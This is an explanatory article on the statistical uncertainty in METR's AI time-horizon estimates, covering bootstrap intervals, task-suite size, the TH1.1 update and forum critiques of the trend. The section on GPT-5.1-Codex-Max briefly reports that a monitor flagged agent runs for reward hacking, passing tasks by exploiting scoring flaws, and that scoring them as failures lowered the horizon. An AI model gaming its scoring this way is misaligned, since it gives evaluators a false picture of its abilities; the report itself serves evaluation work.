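The two descriptions probably refer to different intervals. The March 2026 note is about the horizons of individual models, and one model's 10,000 horizons have the same distribution whether or not other models received the same draws. The paper's description is about the trend, whose interval does depend on whether models share draws. So the 166-to-240-day interval most likely comes from joint resampling, but neither text states outright that each resample applies the same tasks to every model. Readers could check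 this in METR's analysis code, which is on GitHub.

The width of the published interval doesn't settle whether the resampling was independent or joint. If all the models had equally large errors, independent resampling would give about 191 to 226 days, clearly narrower than the published interval. But the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend on only five task families. If their errors were twice as large as the other models', independent resampling would give an interval of about ±15% in the growth rate, close to what joint resampling gives in the example with two groups.

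For the two invented models, the choice has the effect most people would expect. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, joint resampling gives a range of 3.3 to 5.0 months, while independent resampling gives 2.7 to 7.4 months, which is much too wide.

### The paper's sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues also tested how their result changes with different data and methods. For each test, they reported the date when the extended trend line reaches a one-month horizon, rather than the doubling time. For each source of uncertainty, they made 10,000 random changes to the data or method and recorded the spread of dates.

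| Source of uncertainty | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Resampled the tasks |
| Runs | Resampled each model's runs |
| Models | Resampled which models are on the chart |
| Weighting and regularisation | Tried 10 combinations, with and without the family weights, and with different penalties on steep slopes |
| Baseline noise | Multiplied each task's human time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times |

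Together, these gave a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The current version gives the end of that interval as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another, while the first version's range was late 2028 to early 2031. According to the first version, most of the uncertainty came from tasks and runs. The forecast based only on models from 2024 and 2025 is much earlier, with half the probability falling in 2027 or even late 2026, but Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

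Changing the regularisation or the task weights made little difference to the trend, and neither did replacing ordinary least squares with weighted least squares, which usually gives more influence to models with more precise horizons. The regularisation penalties tested ranged from 0.01 to 0.2, so the tests did not include removing the penalty entirely, which METR did in March 2026.

Adding noise to the baselines also had little effect, as the algebra predicts. Independent errors in the lengths of individual tasks mostly average out within a model's curve, and what is left affects all the models that depend on those tasks. But an error that affects all the long tasks in the same direction would change the slope of the trend line. The January 2026 note describes METR researcher Tom Cunningham's concern that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR has systematically misjudged their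 lengths, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

How much this matters again depends on the period. Suppose METR's human times are correct for the shortest tasks but grow gradually too long, reaching twice the correct value at two hours. Over the nearly 12 doublings from GPT-2 to o3, removing that error would raise the doubling time from 207 days to about 226, still within the published interval. If the whole twofold error fell within the 3.6 doublings from GPT-4o to o3, removing it would raise the doubling time from 143 days to almost 200. The note makes the same point about the long-run trend. Task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that depend on length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

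An appendix reports further checks, including dropping RE-Bench, using only the best or the worst baseline for each task, and replacing release dates with estimated training dates. Kwa and colleagues say the results are largely robust to these changes, although they ran the checks on a slightly different version of their data and code. Using the tasks' graded scores instead of a pass or fail had the most visible effect, roughly doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to nearly two hours. Long tasks are more likely to have graded scores, so this error also grows with task length, and Kwa and colleagues think the resulting slope is probably too steep.

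### What the interval leaves fixed

The 166-to-240-day interval accounts for the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. Resampling does not change the models on the chart, the human times, or the assumption that growth is exponential.

The first version of the paper states that it resamples the models as a separate test and that the shaded region around the trend line excludes this variation. The exclusion matters for estimating how fast AI progresses in general, since labs could have released somewhat different models at somewhat different times. The scatter of the models around the line gives a rough idea of the missing uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for the exponential fit, meaning that it accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. With 12 models and an R² of exactly 0.96, the textbook formula for a regression slope gives a doubling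 time between about 181 and 242 days from scatter alone. Combining this with the uncertainty from tasks and runs would widen the published interval by about a fifth. That is probably an upper limit, because some of the scatter is measurement error that the bootstrap already includes.

The interval around the doubling time, like those around single horizons, leaves out errors in the human times. The test with noisy baselines covers these errors only if they are independent from task to task.

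The uncertainty from assuming exponential growth is harder to quantify. Linear and hyperbolic curves fit the data poorly. Kwa and colleagues considered curves with more parameters, such as a double exponential, but judged that these would probably overfit 12 data points. They also point out that the early part of a curve that eventually levels off looks almost the same as an exponential, so the data can't show whether or when growth will slow.

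Some signs suggest that the growth rate was already changing. With only models from 2023 onwards and without the SWAA tasks, the doubling time is 172 days, although "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" describes the difference from 207 as within the margin of error. o3 is also above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). If progress did speed up in 2024, 207 days is an average over a slower period and a faster one. The interval around it would then be a reasonable guide to the uncertainty in that average, but not to the current pace.

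### Comparing two models

People often use the chart to judge whether a new model is better than an existing one. The difference between their log horizons has the same standard error as in the two-model example, so the correlation between the two errors matters here too.

Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether the horizons differ. When each interval extends a factor of 2 in both directions, they stop overlapping only if one horizon is about four times the other. The difference is already statistically significant at the 95% level at a ratio of 2.6 if the errors are independent, 2.1 if their correlation is 0.38, and 1.5 if it is 0.8.

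Most new models in the paper don't reach the stricter of these thresholds. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about twice the horizon of GPT-4o, and the second version has 1.6 times the horizon of the first. Both differences are significant if the correlation is 0.8, but not if it is 0.38. o1 has 1.35 times the horizon of the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not significant in either case. GPT-4o's horizon is only 7% longer than GPT-4 1106's, and with a correlation of 0.38, GPT-4o would have the longer horizon in about 57% of resamples.

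An analyst with METR's data could calculate the interval for a comparison directly instead of assuming these correlations. For each joint resample, they would divide one model's horizon by the other's, and the middle 95% of those ratios would be the interval. If the interval excludes 1, one model is ahead on tasks of this kind. This works only when both models have attempted the same tasks. In January 2026, the lead author advised that, even with the smaller error bars for comparisons, it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best.

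## April 2025 to January 2026: intervals widen as models reach multi-hour tasks

Between February and November 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour to almost five. METR tested each new model on the same 170 tasks, only 14 of which take a person eight hours or more, so each generation failed fewer of them and the intervals widened. In spring 2025, a contributor to a forum thread on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* estimated that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months from o3's roughly 1.5 hours, they would reach 16 hours in about a year, which would be too long for HCAST to measure.

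### How the number of tasks sets the width

Kwa and colleagues explain that to measure a horizon of about t minutes, METR needs many tasks of about that length that the model passes about half the time. The standard error of ln h is approximately 1/√(βd), where d is the number of tasks per unit of ln t, so having more tasks near that length reduces the error.

It comes from asking how much one task reveals about the horizon. If ln h rises by a small amount δ, the log-odds of success on every task rise by βδ, and the chance of success on a task rises by βp(1 − p)δ. A single pass or fail has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the sensitivity and dividing by the variance gives what statisticians call the Fisher information:

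[βp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = β²p(1 − p)

With β = 0.7, a task that the model has a 50% chance of passing contributes 0.12 to the Fisher information. A task with a 99% chance contributes 0.005, so it takes about 25 of those to provide as much information as one task at the horizon.

The curve falls at a rate of βp(1 − p) as ln t rises, and over the whole range it falls by exactly 1, from certain success to certain failure. With d tasks per unit of ln t, the total information over all tasks is therefore βd, and the variance of ln h is about 1/(βd).

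The range from 1 second to 30 hours is a factor of 108,000, or 11.6 units of ln t. If 170 tasks cover it evenly, the density d is 14.7 tasks per unit. With β = 0.7 the standard error is 0.31, and the 95% interval extends a factor of about 1.8 each way. Narrowing it to a factor of 1.2 would take about 1,900 tasks.

This calculation assumes that:

- every task has equal weight
- tasks are independent of one another
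- all runs of a task agree
- METR knows β
- the tasks extend well beyond the horizon in both directions

Task families and unequal weights reduce the effective number of tasks, which widens the interval. When runs of the same task disagree, averaging over them removes some of the chance variation, which narrows the interval a little. With eight runs per task and a correlation of two-thirds between runs, the factor would be 1.7.

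With evenly spaced tasks, the same approximation implies that solving one more task raises ln h by about one spacing, 1/d, which makes the horizon about 7% longer. Among the hours-long tasks in the real suite, d is closer to 10, so one more success adds about 10%.

### When the horizon nears the longest tasks

When there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, having to estimate the slope β adds almost no uncertainty to METR's horizon estimate, because an error in β tilts the curve around its 50% point. As the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, most of the evidence comes from tasks shorter than the horizon. The curve then pivots around a shorter task length, so an error in β also moves the 50% point.

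The table keeps the evenly spread suite of 170 tasks and moves the horizon towards its upper end.

| True horizon | Tasks longer than the horizon | Factor each way if METR knows β | Factor each way if METR estimates β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 h 49 min | 27 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 hours | 9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 30 hours | 0 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

These factors are symmetric because they come from an approximation that treats the errors as small. With larger errors, the upper limit moves further from the estimate than the lower one, because ln h is a ratio. The log-odds of success are a − β ln t, where a sets the height of the curve, so ln h = a/β, which grows without bound as β approaches zero.

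On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a slope (β) of 0.58. Because TH1 has few long tasks, the standard error of that slope is roughly a fifth of its value, so a 95% range would extend about 40% either way. If the 80% horizon stays at 27 minutes and β is 40% higher, the 50% horizon drops to 147 minutes, about half the original estimate. If β is 40% lower, the 50% horizon rises to more than 23 hours, nearly five times the original estimate.

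A bootstrap resample that happens to include harder tasks gives a lower horizon, in a range where METR has many tasks to constrain the estimate. A resample that leaves out most of the long tasks the model failed contains little evidence of where its success rate falls below 50%, so the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

When the slope is estimated, a failure on a very easy task flattens the curve, which can lengthen the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the main sources of uncertainty, separately from the choice of tasks.

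### METR's intervals through 2025

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes the TH1 estimates for the main models of 2025. The last two columns show how far each interval extends below and above the estimate, as a ratio.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 | 28 to 94 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
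| o3 | April | 94 | 48 to 165 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 | 44 to 144 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | 109 | 48 to 235 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 | 68 to 281 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 | 59 to 252 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 | 81 to 411 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

In spring 2025, the upper limits were closer to the estimates than the lower limits were, probably because models failed nearly all the long tasks, which held the upper limits down. Nearly all the widening came from the upper side, and the lower side barely changed until Opus 4.5.

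METR's November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows that by then a few results could move the upper limit by hours. METR used a GPT-5-based monitor to check 385 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench for reward hacking, which is passing by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and staff confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 as failures cut the estimate from about 3 h 48 min to 2 h 45 min and the upper limit from 10 hours to 6.

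Those 14 runs were 4% of the total, equivalent to fewer than four tasks at a little under four runs per task. By the rule of 7% to 10% per task, changing them should move the horizon by roughly 30% to 45%. The two estimates differ by 38%, which is within that range.

METR also found seven faulty tasks, which either relied on tools the agent didn't have or had ambiguous instructions. Without them, the estimate rose from 2 h 42 min to 3 h 28 min. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change. METR warned that the procedure was biased because its staff had looked for faults only in tasks the model failed.

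To find out how long a horizon the suite could still measure, METR built a composite agent that matches the best agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 h 35 min without the seven faulty tasks. These figures are too high for any real agent because the composite benefits from the luckiest model on each task. METR concluded that the suite was not yet saturated, but acknowledged that relatively few tasks remained that models failed.

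METR used the upper end of the interval in a risk assessment. For each bootstrap resample, it calculated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then projected the horizon to April 2026. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 h 25 min. METR judged that models at that level would still be unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

In December 2025, METR published a time horizon estimate of 4 h 49 min for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. The limits in the later table differ slightly, probably because of chance in the bootstrap draws. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR attributed the upper limit of over 20 hours to limited test data and said it would be surprised if the true horizon were that long.

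The formula accounts for most of the interval's width. With a slope of 0.58, about 10 tasks per unit of ln t, and a horizon this close to the end of the suite, it gives a factor of about 3 in each direction. METR's published interval is asymmetric and spans a factor of 11 in total, an average of about 3.4 in each direction.

The slope is low because Opus 4.5 seems to have done better on some longer tasks than on shorter ones. Readers estimated from METR's histograms that it succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours, about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours, and none of the longer ones. A logistic curve can't rise with task length, so the best fit to these results falls slowly. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was no better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, even though its 50% horizon was 1.7 times as long.

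### One length bucket on its own

Without the logistic curve, an analyst could use only the tasks in one length bucket, such as 1 to 4 hours.

Suppose a bucket has 14 tasks and the model passes half. The standard error of its success rate p is √(0.5 × 0.5/14), or 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Dividing the standard error by p(1 − p) gives 0.53 in log-odds, and dividing that by β = 0.7 gives 0.76 in ln h. The 95% interval for the horizon therefore extends by a factor of about 4.5 each way. If the bucket is centred on two hours, that is a range of 27 minutes to 9 hours.

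Fitting the curve to the other tasks as well reduces that factor to about 1.9. For a two-hour horizon and an even spread of tasks, only a quarter of the information comes from tasks between 1 and 4 hours, and half comes from tasks between 25 minutes and 9.6 hours. That wider range would hold about 46 of the 170 tasks. The extra precision depends on the curve having the right shape.

### The 14-task critique

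The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) responded to the Opus 4.5 estimate. It pointed out that frontier time horizons had been between 1 and 4 hours during 2025, a range in which TH1 has just 14 tasks, and argued that people were basing forecasts, research priorities and perhaps investments on results from those 14 tasks. The post stresses that it is not a criticism of METR, which had published the task data that made the count possible.

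METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between 1 and 2 hours. One analysis attributes this to the model failing every task between 2 and 4 hours, which pulled the fitted curve below the 95% intervals for the two preceding buckets. The 2-to-4-hour bucket has only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and the analysis suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such tasks for safety reasons.

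A model can fail all six tasks by chance. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.9, the curve predicts a success rate of about 28% in that bucket. If the tasks are independent and each is all or nothing, the model would fail all six about one time in seven. This would happen more often if several of the tasks come from similar contests.

The mismatch at 1 to 2 hours is also weaker than it looks. That bucket has eight tasks, so if the model either always succeeds or always fails at each one, a 60% success rate has a 95% interval of about ±34 percentage points, which easily includes the curve's prediction of about 42%. The post's interval of ±15 points is too narrow for eight tasks unless runs of the same task are largely independent, and METR's data show that they are not.

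Passing none of the six tasks did lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate, though. If it had passed three, its estimated horizon would have been roughly 75 to 85 minutes, which is still inside METR's published interval of 28 to 94 minutes. The intervals already account for this kind of luck, so the critique is strongest against people who quote the estimates without them.

### Replies on the curve and the trend

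The post also questions the logistic curve. Its author recovered the exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, with β fixed at 0.7, and concluded that the horizon might add little information beyond accuracy. The author thinks the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic assumption.

A METR staff member, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves also produce the exponential trend, and showed one that uses a straight line in log time. Some of those fits were very poor, so the error bars became huge, but the trend remained. On this account, the trend appears because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly in log length and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

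In the evenly spread suite, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.116 to ln h, or about 12% more horizon. Another commenter gave overall scores of 75% for Opus 4.5, 70% for GPT-5 and 66% for o3. From those scores alone, Opus 4.5 would have 1.8 times the horizon of GPT-5 and 2.8 times that of o3, compared with 2.1 and 3.1 in METR's estimates. The horizon is largely accuracy converted into hours, so it can't be more certain than the accuracy is. The five points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 correspond to only eight or nine tasks out of 170.

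Whether one more solved task continues the trend depends on when a model solves it, so the claim that it almost always will is wrong. If accuracy had stopped rising in 2025, the same logistic fit would have shown flat horizons.

One commenter had already recalculated the horizons without assuming that one curve fits all task lengths. This method estimates the success rate at each task length by fitting a straight line to the results for tasks of similar length. The confidence set for the horizon is every length at which a 50% success rate is consistent with the data. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, since tasks of very different lengths no longer contributed to each estimate, but the overall trend was similar. After seeing this, the post's author leaned towards thinking that the choice of a logistic curve did not matter.

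Nguyen and Fithian later replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI models barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to linear in log time elsewhere. The logistic assumption therefore seems weakest for tasks shorter than those the critique is about.

Another dispute was about whether human time predicts difficulty at all once the very short SWAA tasks are removed. The post's author thought that a line through the remaining tasks would be almost vertical and explain very little of the variation. A commenter ran the regression and found that average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 for the full suite, while R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51. Someone involved in building SWAA replied that a shorter range of lengths should lower R². If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain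 none of the variation, however well it predicts difficulty in general.

One commenter defended the chart, saying its trend rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other datasets, not just on those 14 tasks. Another replied that the AI industry had changed so much that the recent rate was the one that mattered, and that nobody had a good measure of it.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew by a factor of 5.2 in nine months, a doubling time of 3.8 months. If the standard errors are taken from METR's intervals and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.38, the 95% interval for that doubling time is about 2 to 12 months. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.5 to 7.6 months. Including the models released in between would narrow these ranges somewhat, but the 2025 data alone still could not clearly separate METR's long-run trend of doubling about every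 seven months from one almost twice as fast.

The post's title refers to a different problem, which none of these replies resolves. HCAST's public documentation describes every task, and most of those around 1.5 to 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity contests or training machine learning models. A developer could raise its models' horizons by training them on similar problems. The author does not accuse any lab of doing this on purpose, but notes that OpenAI openly trains its Codex models for those skills. Bootstrapping can't detect the effect because every resample comes from the same tasks. The effect also wouldn't average out over successive models, as luck would, because labs would keep training for the same skills.

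### Thomas Kwa on reading the intervals

A co-author of METR's 2025 paper replied in the thread that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons people overrate time horizons. Thomas Kwa's note on the measure's limitations followed in January 2026. METR writes "we mean those error bars" about the interval for Opus 4.5, which it gives in full as 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min.

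Kwa said he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a range much narrower than the interval. If the resampled horizons are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, only about 40% of them fall between those two values.

According to the note, the error bars were widening as the benchmark began to saturate. Kwa traces this to early decisions. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one to two years, and it did only the work needed for a robust result because making tasks and timing people on them is very expensive. Horizons then rose about sixfold in nine months. Kwa writes that the suite had been large enough for the original paper, but the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

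He would prefer a more flexible curve than the logistic one, a spline (several smooth pieces joined together) that can only fall as tasks get longer. METR had not used one partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, and partly because there were too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Computing time was another reason, since METR already fits about 300,000 logistic curves to reproduce its results, mostly for the bootstrap. A commenter on the critique had also run into the shortage of tasks. When he let the curve level off at any height and left out SWAA, the fitted success rate on the shortest tasks was about 70%, which he thought looked terrible.

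Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, better results on long tasks near a model's 20% horizon flatten the whole curve and can lower the model's 80% horizon. Kwa recommends the more flexible method to anyone with a large enough benchmark who wants to measure high success rates.

Estimating a horizon at a higher success rate requires many more tasks. For a 99% horizon, Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length bucket, and a model with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of them. The rate of errors in the tasks would also have to be far below 1%. Otherwise even a perfect model might score only 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

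Kwa wrote that METR planned to soon add most of the remaining HCAST tasks and some new ones to the suite. At the end of January METR released TH1.1, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell to 729 minutes.

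## January 2026: what a larger task suite did to the intervals and the trend

METR ran several of the same models on both TH1 and TH1.1, so comparing the results can help show how adding tasks affects bootstrap intervals. Other changes could also have affected the intervals, because METR rewrote some old tasks, revised some human times and moved from Vivaria to Inspect. It kept the same fitting formula and bootstrap method.

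### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and updated 53 of those it kept. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time, and 13 got both. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged from TH1, fewer than half of the new suite.

All the new tasks come from HCAST. METR had not used them in the March 2025 paper, and they later passed its quality checks. The tasks it removed or changed mostly had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work.

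| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with human baselines | 6 | 5 |

The suite grew by 34% overall and by 56% without SWAA, from 104 to 162 tasks. SWAA did not grow, and recent models pass almost all of its tasks. According to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (April 2026), 82 of the 228 tasks are in the 0 to 4 minute range and add almost nothing to an estimate for a model that passes 98% of them.

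Most of the growth came from tasks that nobody has timed. METR estimated the human times for 26 of the 31 long tasks. In the whole suite, the number of tasks with estimated times rose from 21 to about 66, based on the 29% share that Nguyen and Fithian report. TH1.1 therefore gained about 45 tasks with estimated times and only about 13 with usable baselines. A commenter on the forum post said that several researcher-years had gone into the incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench. The bootstrap treats every human time as exact, so a task with an estimated length narrows an interval as much as one with a measured length.

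### Old and new estimates

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed too many changes to the scaffold, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. METR's release lists old and new figures for seven models. The horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Upper limit ÷ lower limit, TH1 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit, TH1.1 |
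|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
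| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% | 11.5 | 4.3 |

(All of these figures, for both suites, date from before March 2026, when METR removed the penalty on steep slopes.)

METR describes the intervals for more recent models as significantly tighter, citing Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. No other model's interval narrowed nearly as much. The interval for o3 narrowed somewhat, those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 barely changed in relative width, and those for the two GPT-4 models got slightly wider.

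### Why the long tasks helped one model most

The new long tasks provide much more information about some models than about others. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9 has about an 8% chance of passing a 16-hour task, so that task provides only 28% as much information about its horizon as a one-hour task would. A model with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 33% chance of passing the same task, which provides about 90% as much information about its horizon as a five-hour task would. Long tasks also reduce the uncertainty in the slope, and that uncertainty was large for Opus 4.5 on TH1.

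A rough calculation separates the effect of the long tasks from that of the rest. It treats each task as one independent result and assumes that task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each of three ranges. Both suites have 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. TH1 has 90 tasks of 1 minute to 8 hours and 14 of 8 to 30 hours, while TH1.1 has 131 and 31. The table shows the factor by which a 95% interval would extend in each direction when METR estimates both the horizon and the slope.

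| Tasks | 1-hour horizon, slope 0.9 | 5-hour horizon, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| TH1 plus 17 more long tasks | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| TH1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The 17 additional long tasks account for most of the narrowing of the interval for the five-hour model, even though the other ranges gained 41 tasks, but they contribute very little for the one-hour model. METR's intervals for Opus 4.5 extend by an average factor of 3.4 on TH1 and 2.1 on TH1.1. The calculation matches the second figure but underestimates the first, probably because it assumes that errors are small.

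The calculation also predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval would narrow from a factor of 1.8 each way to 1.6, but METR's figures are 1.8 on both suites. The change of platform seems to have hidden the improvement. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the old tasks in Inspect, the interval was 27 to 114 minutes, a factor of 2.1. With Inspect used for both suites, the factor falls from 2.1 to 1.8, about the proportional narrowing predicted.

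### The doubling times

METR fitted the trend to three sets of models.

| Models | TH1 doubling time (days) | TH1.1 doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 195.8 [162, 223] | 196.5 |
| Released since 2023 | 165.3 [129, 211] | 130.8 [107, 161] |
| Released since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row is partly due to shared data. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both trends use the TH1 estimates for those models, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the most leverage on the long-run slope. The horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell the most, but those models were released close to the average release date in the full series, so their lower horizons hardly change the slope. They do bend the trend slightly, and METR notes that the combined series looks a little less linear.

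The two suites give different trends from 2023 onwards, with a doubling time of 165 days under the earlier suite and 131 days under TH1.1. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, which refers to the reduction in doubling time. The growth rate is 26% higher, at 2.8 doublings a year instead of 2.2.

METR's table has no interval for the trend since 2024. The interval for the trend since 2023 extends about a fifth below and above the estimated growth rate. If the trend since 2024 were equally uncertain, its doubling time would have an interval of about 72 to 109 days, with the TH1 figure at the upper limit. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the period is shorter.

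### How shifts in opposite directions changed the slope

Higher TH1.1 estimates for recent models explain only a small part of the steeper trend since 2023. Six of the models in the table of old and new estimates had the longest horizon METR had measured when they came out. (Claude Opus 4 was slightly behind o3.) A least-squares line through those six gives a doubling time of 172 days with the TH1 estimates and 137 days with the TH1.1 estimates. METR's figures of 165 and 131 differ by almost the same amount, so the change doesn't depend on which other models METR included.

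About three-quarters of the extra steepness in the six-model trend comes from lower time horizon estimates for GPT-4. Changing only the two GPT-4 estimates would have shortened the doubling time from 172 to 145 days, while changing only the estimates for the four 2025 models would have shortened it to 161 days.

None of the shifts is large compared with the growth over the period. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1. But the shifts tilt the trend line because they go in opposite directions at its two ends. Errors of this kind don't cancel, unlike the shared shifts that Kwa and colleagues describe.

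The change of platform cannot explain all of the fall in GPT-4's horizon. OpenAI retired the March 2023 version before METR moved to Inspect, so METR ran it on Vivaria for both suites, and its horizon still fell by 35%.

GPT-4's horizon is also unusually fragile because it lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range across which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes. The point where success rates cross 50% is poorly defined there, so a small change in the tasks can move it a long way. With a slope of 0.8, the 57% fall in GPT-4 1106's horizon is equivalent to its success rate on 8.5-minute tasks dropping from a half to a third.

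When Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend to fit this flat stretch, the horizons of six models in the 2 to 15 minute range changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. They conclude that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A trend that starts with GPT-4 therefore begins in the range where increasing the horizon by a given factor is easiest.

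### Why landing inside the old interval is weak reassurance

METR points out that the new estimates generally lie inside the old intervals. An exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0 minutes. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 130.8 days, just above the old lower limit of 129, but the old estimate of 165 days is outside the new interval of 107 to 161.

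The more serious problem, which METR raises itself, is that the old interval describes how much the doubling time would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1.1 mostly reuses the old tasks. If METR had replaced a single task, the new estimate would almost certainly have been inside the old interval, and that result would have been uninformative.

The amount of overlap determines how much change to expect. Suppose a quantity is an average over independent tasks, with N₁ tasks in the old suite, N₂ in the new one, and m in both. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then proportional to

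1/N₁ + 1/N₂ − 2m/(N₁N₂)

while the variance of the old average is proportional to 1/N₁. The more tasks the suites share, the smaller the difference should be.

SWAA provides little information about models released since 2023, so a rough calculation for the trend can leave it out. That leaves N₁ = 104 tasks in the old suite and N₂ = 162 in the new one, which keeps 89 of the old tasks. The growth rate rose by 0.58 doublings a year, from 2.21 to 2.79. The old interval implies a standard error of about 0.28, so the increase is about 2.1 times that. How surprising this is depends on whether the 53 updated tasks count as the same tasks.

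| Tasks the suites share | Expected standard error of the change, relative to the old one | Observed change, in expected standard errors | Chance of a change this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 36 (the updated tasks count as new) | 1.09 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 89 (the updated tasks count as the same) | 0.74 | 2.8 | 0.5% |

The change would have been unremarkable if TH1.1 had been an entirely new suite. Because it kept most of the old tasks, the change is harder to attribute to chance in task selection. The last row probably overstates how unusual the change is, because METR also made new runs, changed platforms and used a slightly different set of models, and the formula ignores the variation each of these adds. A doubling time is also not a simple average over tasks. The true figure is probably between the second and third rows.

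A paired comparison would settle this properly. It would use the 243 tasks that appear in either suite and only the models with runs on both. In each resample, the analyst would draw families and tasks once, fit one trend to the drawn tasks in TH1 and another to those in TH1.1, and record the difference between the two growth rates. Shared tasks would affect both trends alike, so most of the chance variation they introduce would cancel. If the middle 95% of the differences excluded zero, the change of tasks would have altered the trend by more than chance selection from one pool can explain.

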